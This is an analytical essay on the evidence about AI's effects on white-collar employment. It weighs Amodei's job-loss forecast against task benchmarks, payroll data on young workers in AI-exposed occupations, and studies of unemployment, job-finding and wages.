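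Task length also matters, even within GDPval, where AI did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and got steadily worse on longer ones. An agent that does well on single tasks can still fail at almost every project that combines several of them. Suppose a project has ten parts, AI gets each part right 70% of the time, and the client rejects the project if any part is wrong. If the errors are independent, AI completes only 0.7^10, or about 3%, of such projects.

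The low score on freelance projects is weak evidence that accountants' jobs are safe, because those projects include work such as animating videos, which accountants don't do. GDPval is closer to ordinary office work, but it makes that work easier by explaining each task in full. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Neither test includes work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues.

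### What AI can do in late 2026

These scores are more than a year old, so they are not a reliable guide to the limits of AI in December 2026. Agents now take on whole software projects. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies in June 2026, and that there were similar gains in finance, law and translation. Lund and colleagues put the best models of mid-2026 about 26% above GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests, though we can't convert index points into a share of anyone's job.

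The length of the tasks AI can handle is probably more informative. Frank and colleagues reported that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace has continued, it has grown about 25-fold since October 2025. Agents were weakest on long projects in 2025, so this trend would raise their scores on the Remote Labor Index more than on GDPval.

However, AI's abilities are still uneven, or "stubbornly jagged", as Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, calls them. In July 2026 he wrote that there was no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Claude handled every task (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). People who knew more about a field also got better results from Claude and recovered better from its mistakes, which fits the view that AI complements experts, at least for now.

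Amodei replies that the gaps don't last. AI companies collect the tasks their models fail and train the next model on them. For example, image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this weakness was permanent until developers fixed it. GDPval describes a smaller problem, black squares that GPT-5 left in more than half of the PDF files it made. Telling the model to check its work thoroughly was enough to eliminate them, but the same instructions reduced serious formatting errors in slides only from 86% to 64%. Nobody has shown that the gaps that matter most in an office, such as knowing what a client really wants, will close as easily as the problem with drawing hands did.

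### Where displaced workers could go

Amodei's second step matters most for employment in the long run. He points out that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities. If AI took over only one of these fields, graduates could move to the other two, but not if it took over all three at once.

Mazeika and colleagues make the same argument about jobs that don't exist yet. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people could learn work that calculators couldn't do. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have most of a person's general mental abilities, so it could learn the new jobs too.

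That seems plausible for a system with such broad abilities, but no test has yet shown that one exists. The history of automation can't settle the question either, because earlier machines, such as AT&T's switches, couldn't do the new jobs that people moved into.

Displaced office workers might move into physical work, which makes up most of the remaining 39% of American employment, but it pays much less. Murugan and colleagues found that white-collar workers receive 74.2% of all American wages. If that figure covers the same occupations as their 61%, the average worker outside office and knowledge work earns a little over half as much as the average worker in it. Millions of newcomers would probably lower that pay further. Amodei also expects AI to speed up the development of robots, so he thinks physical work will protect people only for a short time.

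He is less sure about work where people want to deal with another person. Customer service already uses a lot of AI, and some people say they find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. He accepts that a human touch matters for some tasks but doubts there are enough such tasks to employ nearly everyone.

Comparative advantage gives economists another reason to expect that people will still have work. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it can pay to use AI where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Amodei objects that wages might then be very low. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours, and AI can write an equally good one for $2. No client will pay the person more than $2, or 20 cents an hour. If hiring someone also costs the client $3 in time and paperwork, using AI is cheaper even if the person works for free.

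This example assumes that anyone can buy as much AI as they want for $2 a report. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it for the most valuable work and charge more for other work, so people can earn better wages doing it. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only if AI remains expensive to run in large amounts, however capable it is.

Amodei also worries that the workers AI displaces first would have the most trouble moving to other jobs. In programming, AI went from the level of a mediocre coder to that of a very strong one, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. If AI overtakes people in order of general ability, from lowest to highest, retraining won't help much, because people who lose one job will be at a disadvantage in the next one too. He fears this could create a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or earn very low wages.

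### Cheap copies and expensive checking

Training a leading AI model is expensive, but running another copy of it is cheap. Once a firm has one agent that can prepare tax returns, it can start a thousand more at once, without the recruiting and training that a thousand more accountants would require. This is the main reason to think AI could spread faster than electric motors did.

GDPval gives an idea of how much of this advantage reaches the employer. GPT-5 did the tasks 90 times as fast as professionals and at less than 1/400 of the cost. But someone has to check the work and redo it if it isn't good enough. If a professional gives AI one try at each task, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the average time as

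*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time AI takes, *R* is the time a professional takes to check the result, *H* is the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and *w* is the share of tasks that AI wins. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if AI kept GPT-5's speed but won more often.

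| Share of tasks AI wins | Average time per task | Change from 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 15% longer |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 11% shorter |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 52% shorter |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 72% shorter |

A professional would have lost time using GPT-4o and saved only a little with GPT-5. Even perfect AI would cut the time by only 72% if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. The calculation underestimates the time saved because it treats every losing result as worthless, when many were usable. But it also ignores the harm from a catastrophic mistake that nobody catches.

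An employer can save the remaining 28% only by checking the AI's work less. Cheap copies could therefore replace whole teams quickly where employers trust AI without checking, but much more slowly elsewhere. The forecast depends heavily on how fast reliability will improve, which is disputed.

Amodei agrees that some firms will take years to adopt AI, which he says is why he allowed up to five years for the job losses. He suspects that AI capable of most or all jobs will exist much sooner. He also expects start-ups to speed up the change, either by helping older firms use AI or by taking their customers. A firm that never adopted AI could then lose office jobs because a competitor with a tenth of the staff took its business. By June 2026, he wrote, teams of a few people had built companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A few such companies have little effect on national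 employment, though.

### An economy that looks ordinary

The political writer Richard Hanania argued in November 2026 that there were hardly any of the economic signs we might expect if AI were about to take over most office work. According to Lichtenberg's summary of his figures, world economic growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the 3.2% of the 2010s, and interest rates looked normal. New claims for unemployment benefits in the United States averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

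Similar warnings have a long history of failing. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Chicago Booth Review compares Amodei's forecast with Simon's and with much older fears, such as those behind Queen Elizabeth I's refusal to grant a patent for a knitting machine in 1589. Simon's forecast is the closest parallel because he also expected machines to become good at everything. But machines did not become that capable in the time he predicted, so we can learn little from his mistake about what happens to jobs once they are.

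Amodei says his forecast covers the years up to 2030. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, and that some critics had missed the time range and thought he was describing the present. Ordinary unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute his forecast, but it leaves less time for it to come true. Unemployment would have to rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year from June 2026 to reach 10% by May 2030, and by about four points a year to reach 20%. McCrory, Amodei's own head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

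Interest rates are better evidence against this view than unemployment, because they depend on what people expect. If investors thought AI would soon make the economy grow by 10% a year, firms would want to borrow more and households would have less reason to save, and both would push rates up. Normal rates suggest that investors don't expect growth that fast. Investors may be wrong, and rates also depend on central banks and government debt.

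Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs also expect job losses to grow, but more slowly and on a smaller scale, with a larger effect on employment after 2027. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, mostly during recessions. Many of these workers would find other jobs while others were losing theirs, so even if 9% were displaced, unemployment would rise by much less than Amodei forecasts.

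### Amodei and the Jevons paradox

On 5 May 2026 Amodei shared a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and sounded much more hopeful. He made his remark there about the remaining 10% of a job, which he expected to expand until it filled people's working time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He referred to the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 Jevons observed that James Watt's steam engine had made coal a more efficient source of energy (Angelo, 2026, *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*). Britain then burned more coal, because so many more businesses found it worth using. If AI makes legal work cheaper in the same way, people may buy so much more of it that demand for lawyers rises.

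The paradox is another name for a high elasticity of demand, and it doesn't apply to everything. Under the formula for labour saving and demand, if AI does 90% of the work, the number of lawyers needed rises from 100 to 316 when the elasticity is 1.5 but falls to 32 when it is 0.5. Better service could also increase demand. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, imagines a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so has more time to understand what a client wants. Amodei himself said that companies can either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have.

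He had already made this argument in his January essay, so these remarks were not a retreat. The essay's passage on farming uses the same 90% and 10% to describe a middle stage, in which machines do most of the work and people still prosper by doing the rest. Farm employment collapsed in the next stage, when machines took over nearly everything. He expects AI to overcome its remaining weaknesses, so people can't count on keeping the last 10% of the work. Even on stage with Dimon, he warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

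A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be an intrinsic property of the technology. In a footnote he added that AI's pace might overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. Amodei has qualified his May 2025 forecast without withdrawing it. He now puts more emphasis on ways it could be wrong, and the June essay's chapter on the economy doesn't repeat the 10% to 20% figure or give a date.

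His company is planning for a similarly wide range of outcomes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces a policy framework with separate recommendations for unemployment of about 5%, for 10% and for an unprecedented level. The lowest level is less than one percentage point above the American rate in June 2026.

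## The view that beginners lose first

Amodei's May 2025 forecast singled out entry-level jobs. Some economists see early signs of trouble in those jobs, though on a far smaller scale than he predicted and without any general loss of employment. They think young people are finding fewer openings in occupations where AI can do much of the work beginners used to do.

Erik Brynjolfsson, the best-known of them, published the main evidence with two Stanford colleagues in August 2025 and revised it a year later. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares young workers to the canaries that miners took underground, because gas affected the birds before it affected people. Brynjolfsson and Nela Richardson, the chief economist of the payroll company ADP, now also track the figures on a public dashboard (Lichtenberg, 2026, *It's not going away*).

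### Payroll records of millions of workers

ADP runs the payroll of firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only full-time workers under 70. That left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Using the same firms throughout prevents a company's switch to ADP from looking like new hiring, but it leaves out new firms and firms that closed. Very few firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, about twice as fast as in the country as a whole.

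The researchers matched each worker's job title to an occupation. When a title was missing, as it was for about 30% of workers, they took it from the same person's earlier or later records where they could. They then ranked the occupations by the half-credit exposure scores that GPT-4 produced in 2023 and divided the ranking into fifths. Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies. The shares in the table come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses a very similar sample.

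| Fifth of occupations | Examples | Share of workers, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed | Cleaners, plumbers, construction labourers | 6.4% |
| Second | Electricians, cooks, nursing assistants | 13.7% |
| Third | Nurses, truck drivers, primary school teachers | 13.9% |
| Fourth | Lawyers, graphic designers, shipping clerks | 27.7% |
| Most exposed | Accountants, receptionists, software developers | 38.3% |

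Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call the last two fifths of occupations "AI-exposed". These contain two-thirds of the workers in the sample, so the label covers most office work, including many jobs that AI is not close to taking over.

### Six facts and a 19% gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread job loss. Employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth.
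2. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap is growing. It was 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving their jobs.
5. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising where they mostly use AI as a helper.
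6. Employers have adjusted the number of workers much more than base pay.

The 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For every 100 people aged 22 to 25 who worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the other three fifths, 100 had become about 110. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast, they would also have reached 110, and

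0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

which is 19% too few. Employment itself fell by only 11%, and the rest of the gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

This way of measuring counts some people twice. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of an accountant lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed jobs they are compared with. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%. If the split between exposed and less exposed jobs had stayed as it was in 2022, employment in exposed jobs would also have fallen by 1.9%. It is now about 9% below that level (0.89 ÷ 0.98 = 0.91). This 9% is closer than the 19% gap between the two groups to the share of exposed jobs that young people have lost to the shift.

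Neither figure would be noticeable in national statistics. In November 2022, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the workers on the dashboard, and about 57% of that age group in the study's sample had exposed jobs. A shortfall of 21 for every 100 young workers in exposed jobs is about 0.9% of everyone in the sample, which ordinary growth over a year or two could easily hide.

Earlier versions of the study reported headline declines of 13%, with data to July 2025, and 16%, with data to September 2025. The 16% in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) came from a statistical model that adjusted for other changes at each firm. The model compared young workers in exposed jobs with their colleagues in other jobs, so if a bank cut all its staff by a tenth because business was bad, those cuts weren't attributed to AI. The new 19% figure compares totals without that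 adjustment. On this new measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in a year, not from 13% to 19%.

The simpler measure is easier to understand, but a change of method that produces a bigger number deserves some suspicion. When the researchers applied the original model and sample rules to the newest data, they found declines of about 5% in the most exposed fifth and about 12% in the next fifth. The 5% decline was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

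The decline has continued since the study's data ended. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year before, the 34th month in a row with a yearly fall. The yearly fall in June was 4.3%, according to ADP Research, but one month's improvement means little. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed. Anyone who was 23 in late 2022 is now in this older group, so some of the people who missed out on highly exposed jobs as beginners may still be missing out on them.

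Young women are affected more than young men, mainly because more of them do office work. On the dashboard, 65% of women and about 51% of men work in the two most exposed fifths. Within the most exposed fifth, employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. But young women's employment also grew more slowly than young men's in the least exposed fifth, so most of the difference in the most exposed fifth probably has little to do with AI.

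### Fewer people hired

People leave this age group when they turn 26, so it shrinks quickly if firms hire fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has 100 young accountants, and 30 of them leave or turn 26 each year. If it hires 26 replacements instead of 30, it has 96 a year later, a decline of 4%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports a similar decline, 3.8% a year, for young workers in exposed occupations.

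The payroll records fit this pattern. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues counted how many people joined and left each group of jobs over a year, as a share of those employed there at the start. Both rates have fallen for all ages since 2022. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the exposed jobs, while departures fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed. A wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect on departures.

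There is little sign that employers who want fewer beginners are also offering them less money. Starting pay for young workers shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. However, the records cover only base pay, not bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Wages can also take years to adjust.

### Learning from books and learning from practice

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that beginners are vulnerable because their knowledge is mostly codified, meaning that it is written down and can be learned from courses, textbooks and manuals. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A new auditor knows from her degree how a lease should appear in the accounts, but a language model has been trained on the same textbooks. Her manager also knows from experience which of a client's explanations to doubt. If AI prepares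 the first draft, the manager needs less help from beginners and can apply her own judgement to more clients. This fits Molly Kinder's experience with Claude and student researchers at Brookings.

If this is right, job losses should be largest among the youngest workers and where people hand tasks over to AI completely. The researchers tested this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. A request to format a document counts as automating use, for example, while a request to explain a subject or check the user's own work counts as complementary use. The table shows how both kinds of use, and exposure in general, relate to the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points. The figures for automating and complementary use show the difference associated with one standard deviation more of that use.

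| Age | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Employment among the youngest workers is much lower in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. This relationship weakens steadily with age and is statistically clear only for people up to 30. Where people use AI to complement their work, employment is slightly higher among those over 40, and the differences for younger groups are too small to distinguish from zero. Newer records of Claude use show a similar pattern. The difference between the two kinds of use is the strongest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously depend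 on whether AI automates work or complements it.

The measure of complementary use gives some odd results, though. Maintenance and repair workers are among the occupations with the highest share of it, although AI can't do most of their work. Their jobs may be safe because AI hardly affects them, not because it makes them more productive. The calculation reduces this problem by accounting for overall Claude use in each occupation.

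The researchers also tried to measure the two kinds of knowledge directly. They had an OpenAI model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate from 1 to 10 how much each job depends on codified and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

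I would expect this pattern if the theory were true, but it's weak support.

The link between codified knowledge and young workers' employment disappears when the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so anything else that has hurt graduates' jobs could explain it. The link between tacit knowledge and older workers' employment remains after the same adjustment. Customer service also fits this view poorly. The instructions to the OpenAI model listed it as an example of tacit knowledge, yet young customer service workers are among those whose numbers have fallen most.

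Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and it shrinks when they account for education. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

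### The lost first rung

A beginner's job is also training. Junior lawyers and analysts learn from experienced people while doing routine work for them. If firms give that work to AI and stop hiring juniors, they may have too few experienced people in ten or twenty years. The experienced radiologists iKang kept, for instance, will eventually retire.

The economist Enrique Ide models a version of this worry mathematically in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and reaches that expert's level of skill. The best experts therefore spread their methods by taking on several novices each, and this is what makes the economy grow.

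Suppose ten top lawyers each need four juniors, so 40 juniors learn from the best. AI then does half of the juniors' work, and each top lawyer needs only two. The other 20 juniors find jobs with less skilled lawyers, who couldn't previously afford to hire anyone, so no junior is unemployed. Output rises at first, because AI does the routine work better and more lawyers are in business. But the next generation has 20 top lawyers instead of 40, because only 20 juniors learned from the best, and growth slows.

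Junior lawyers would pay for a place with a top lawyer, since it would raise their income for life. Most have no savings, though, and borrowing is hard because a bank can't repossess a lawyer's judgement if she defaults. They can accept lower wages, but only down to zero. So they mostly offer their work in return for the place, and AI makes that work less valuable.

There is little direct evidence on whether this is happening. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Such moves could also explain part of the Stanford gap, because small firms are rare in the ADP sample and graduates who join them may be missing from the data. They would also fit with unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, which *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found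 did not rise significantly.

### Why firms might keep training beginners

Firms have an interest in avoiding a shortage of experts. If AI makes experienced people more productive, they become more valuable, and so do the beginners who will one day have that experience. A firm that trains nobody will have to hire experienced staff from competitors at rising salaries. American hospitals have so far acted as if they expect to need more experts, offering a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

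AI could also let each expert train more people. If it reduced supervision enough for each top lawyer to handle three times as many cases, each would need six juniors, even with only two per case. Sixty juniors would then learn from the best, up from 40, and growth would speed up. Ide thinks the early evidence fits a loss of junior places better than this kind of expansion. He suggests that AI may not yet save experts enough time, or that they can only pay attention to so many people at once. New tasks that need juniors would also help, whether or not experts could handle more cases.

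A shortage might also correct itself. Ide mentions research by Friebel and others in which AI leads firms to freeze hiring, after which their balance of junior and senior staff fluctuates. A later correction would do little to help people who graduated during the freeze, and firms would still need years to develop experienced staff.

All these reasons are weaker because the firm that pays for the training may not get the benefit. A trained auditor can leave for a competitor that never trained anyone, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. Firms can reduce the risk by paying beginners less while they learn, but the Stanford data show no general fall in young workers' starting pay in exposed jobs.

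Training a beginner also makes financial sense only if the firm will still need her once she is an expert. An accounting firm considering a 22-year-old in 2026 would be investing in someone who may be fully experienced by 2036. If its partners believe Amodei, they may expect AI to do experienced auditors' work by then and decide not to hire her. If they are wrong, the firm will be short of experienced auditors.

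## Whether exposed occupations have lost jobs

Most studies find no sign that occupations with high exposure scores have lost jobs since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI were replacing office workers of every age, these occupations should have done worse than others. Some research from 2026, however, finds that unemployed people from exposed occupations are taking longer to get hired. The surveys behind most of this research are also too small to detect a few hundred thousand extra people out of work.

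### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Most American studies use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It records the last occupation of people who are out of work, so researchers can give them an exposure score too.

In *AI and Jobs*, an August 2025 study for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag ranked occupations by Felten's ability-based exposure scores and divided them into fifths. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Because unemployment figures miss displaced workers who leave the labour force or change occupation, they also checked for both. People in the most exposed fifth were the least likely to leave the labour force within a year, and the share leaving had been roughly flat since 2022.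 Workers in that fifth were also moving to less exposed occupations less often than in 2018. Employment was still growing in the industries that employ the most exposed workers.

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* extends the same calculation into 2026. By then unemployment had risen by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 in the least exposed. SIEPR reasonably takes this as a sign that the job market is weakening for everyone, but the exposed workers' advantage had shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. If both calculations start from the same 2022 level, unemployment after early 2025 rose by almost half a point in the most exposed fifth and fell slightly in the least exposed.

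Measuring the change in percentage points also affects the comparison, because exposed workers had lower unemployment to begin with. For example, if the rate had been 2% in the most exposed fifth and 5% in the least exposed, a rise of 0.77 points would have increased unemployment by nearly 40% in the first group, while a rise of 0.85 points would have increased it by 17% in the second.

In the Anthropic report that introduced observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group after ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

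The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the mix of occupations instead. Its first study, published by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had hardly changed, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 reached a similar result, finding no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) gives a short account.

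The Yale researchers wrote that their method would detect widespread job losses but could miss smaller ones. If an occupation with 50,000 workers disappeared, for instance, the share of Americans in highly exposed jobs would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points.

### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs. If a share *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs each month, and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

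*s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

when nobody enters or leaves the labour force. With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, the rate is 3.8%. If *f* falls to 20%, it rises to 4.8%, although people are losing their jobs no faster than before.

Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among young workers. Unemployed people were taking longer to find a new job, while the rate at which workers in exposed occupations lost or left their jobs had not increased.

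Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, had reported a similar pattern in August. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, they ranked occupations by Webb's patent-based score and split the ranking into four groups. The rate at which people leave unemployment used to rise and fall together in all four groups, but since 2023 it has fallen most in the highly exposed occupations.

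They also grouped workers by how steadily they are usually employed. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points among the 55% of the population who almost always have a job. It fell by only 2 points among the 14% who also work regularly but are unemployed more often. In the recession of 2007–09, the rate fell by 19 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the recent fall is more concentrated among people who rarely need to look for work than the fall in that recession was.

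In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), the same economists calculated how much each group contributed to the national slowdown between July 2023 and March 2026. Steadily employed people from exposed occupations had the largest fall, but they accounted for at most a third of the slowdown because few of the unemployed are in this group. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half.

Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is the main reason the steadily employed have fallen behind, which goes further than their evidence. Exposed occupations also differ from others in pay, education and industry, and Webb's patent counts are a weak guide to what chatbots can do. The same gap opened briefly in the early 2000s. They attribute that gap to the spread of personal computers, but the dot-com boom also ended then, and many technology workers lost their jobs.

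### Unemployment claims in California

Claims for unemployment benefits are one way to check whether exposed workers are losing jobs faster. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches the state's claims to exposure scores every month. Up to May 2026, it found no statewide surge in claims and no statistically significant increase over pre-pandemic levels in the share of claims from exposed workers.

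Unemployment claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims from workers with low exposure did not change noticeably. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, and across California they were especially high in technology sectors. Firms in the Bay Area and in technology probably adopted AI earliest, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so the concentration of claims there doesn't show whether AI or those cutbacks caused the rise.

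The latest figures don't suggest that things are getting worse. In the September 2026 update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had fallen from about 52,200 to 49,900 when exposure was measured by what AI could do, and from 71,800 to 65,300 when it was measured by what people use AI for.

Unemployment claims are a good measure of layoffs but a poor measure of reduced hiring, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't file one.

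### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

An exposure score is the same for every accountant, whether or not her employer has bought AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares people who use AI with people who don't in Denmark, where the statistics office can send a survey to every resident's digital mailbox and match the answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about AI chatbots. They worked in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

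Up to December 2024, earnings and hours had changed by about the same amount for chatbot users as for similar workers who didn't use chatbots. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users, and none of the 11 occupations studied showed a significant effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also had no unusual changes in hiring, departures or total pay. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but firms that adopted chatbots weren't responsible.

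The work itself had changed more. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI, and about 8% elsewhere, had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

Chatbot users had also changed occupation more often since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office support, two of the exposed occupations in the study. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few users moved to raise the average for all users. People often change occupation because someone offers them more money, so chatbot use may not have caused the faster growth.

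This is probably the best evidence that early chatbots had little effect on employment, because it uses actual adoption and official pay records. However, the records end before AI agents were in common use. The comparison would also miss any effect that was the same for users and non-users. For example, if AI lowered what clients will pay for advertising copy, marketing staff who avoid chatbots might lose as much work as those who use them.

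### Evidence of job losses, lower pay and job gains

Most exposure scores stay fixed while AI improves. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) used AI models to estimate how much of each task AI could do at five stages, from the systems that preceded ChatGPT to AI agents. For customer service representatives, the estimate rose from about 50% with early language models to more than 80% with models that can reason step by step. The paper then compared American survey data for October 2022 to March 2023 with data for the same months two years later. Greater exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours, particularly for men and for workers under 30 or over 50.

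Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis similarly wrote in August 2025 that the country "may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement" (quoted in CFO Brew, 2025).

Employers could also respond to AI by paying people less. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment, but they report a 6.7% decline in inflation-adjusted wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

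Edlich and Slok work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with a financial interest in which companies profit from AI, although it isn't obvious which result would suit it best. The size of the effect is a better reason for caution, because Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out a wage effect above 2% among Danish chatbot users, and the Stanford payroll study found no clear link between exposure and young workers' starting pay. Few service jobs involve much use of Claude, so the 24.3% figure may depend on a small number of occupations.

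Some studies find job gains. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative AI* (2025), found that employment had grown where AI exposure was higher. SIEPR cites research by Ramp, an expense-management company, in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms bought AI. The firms that spent the most per employee accounted for this growth. However, firms that are already expanding have more money for software, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Still, gains are possible where demand for an occupation's work is elastic enough.

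### Why the results differ

Several of these studies cover nearly the same years and the same country, and some use the same survey.

| Study | Comparison | Result for exposed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Most and least exposed fifths, to early 2025 | Unemployment rose 0.64 points less |
| SIEPR | The same fifths, to 2026 | Unemployment rose 0.08 points less |
| Kaymak | More and less exposed occupations, since late 2022 | Unemployment rose more |
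| Dominski and Lee | Occupations by growth in exposure, to early 2025 | Lower employment, higher unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users, to late 2024 | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
| Edlich and Slok | Occupations by use of Claude, to 2025 | Slower wage growth, no effect on employment |

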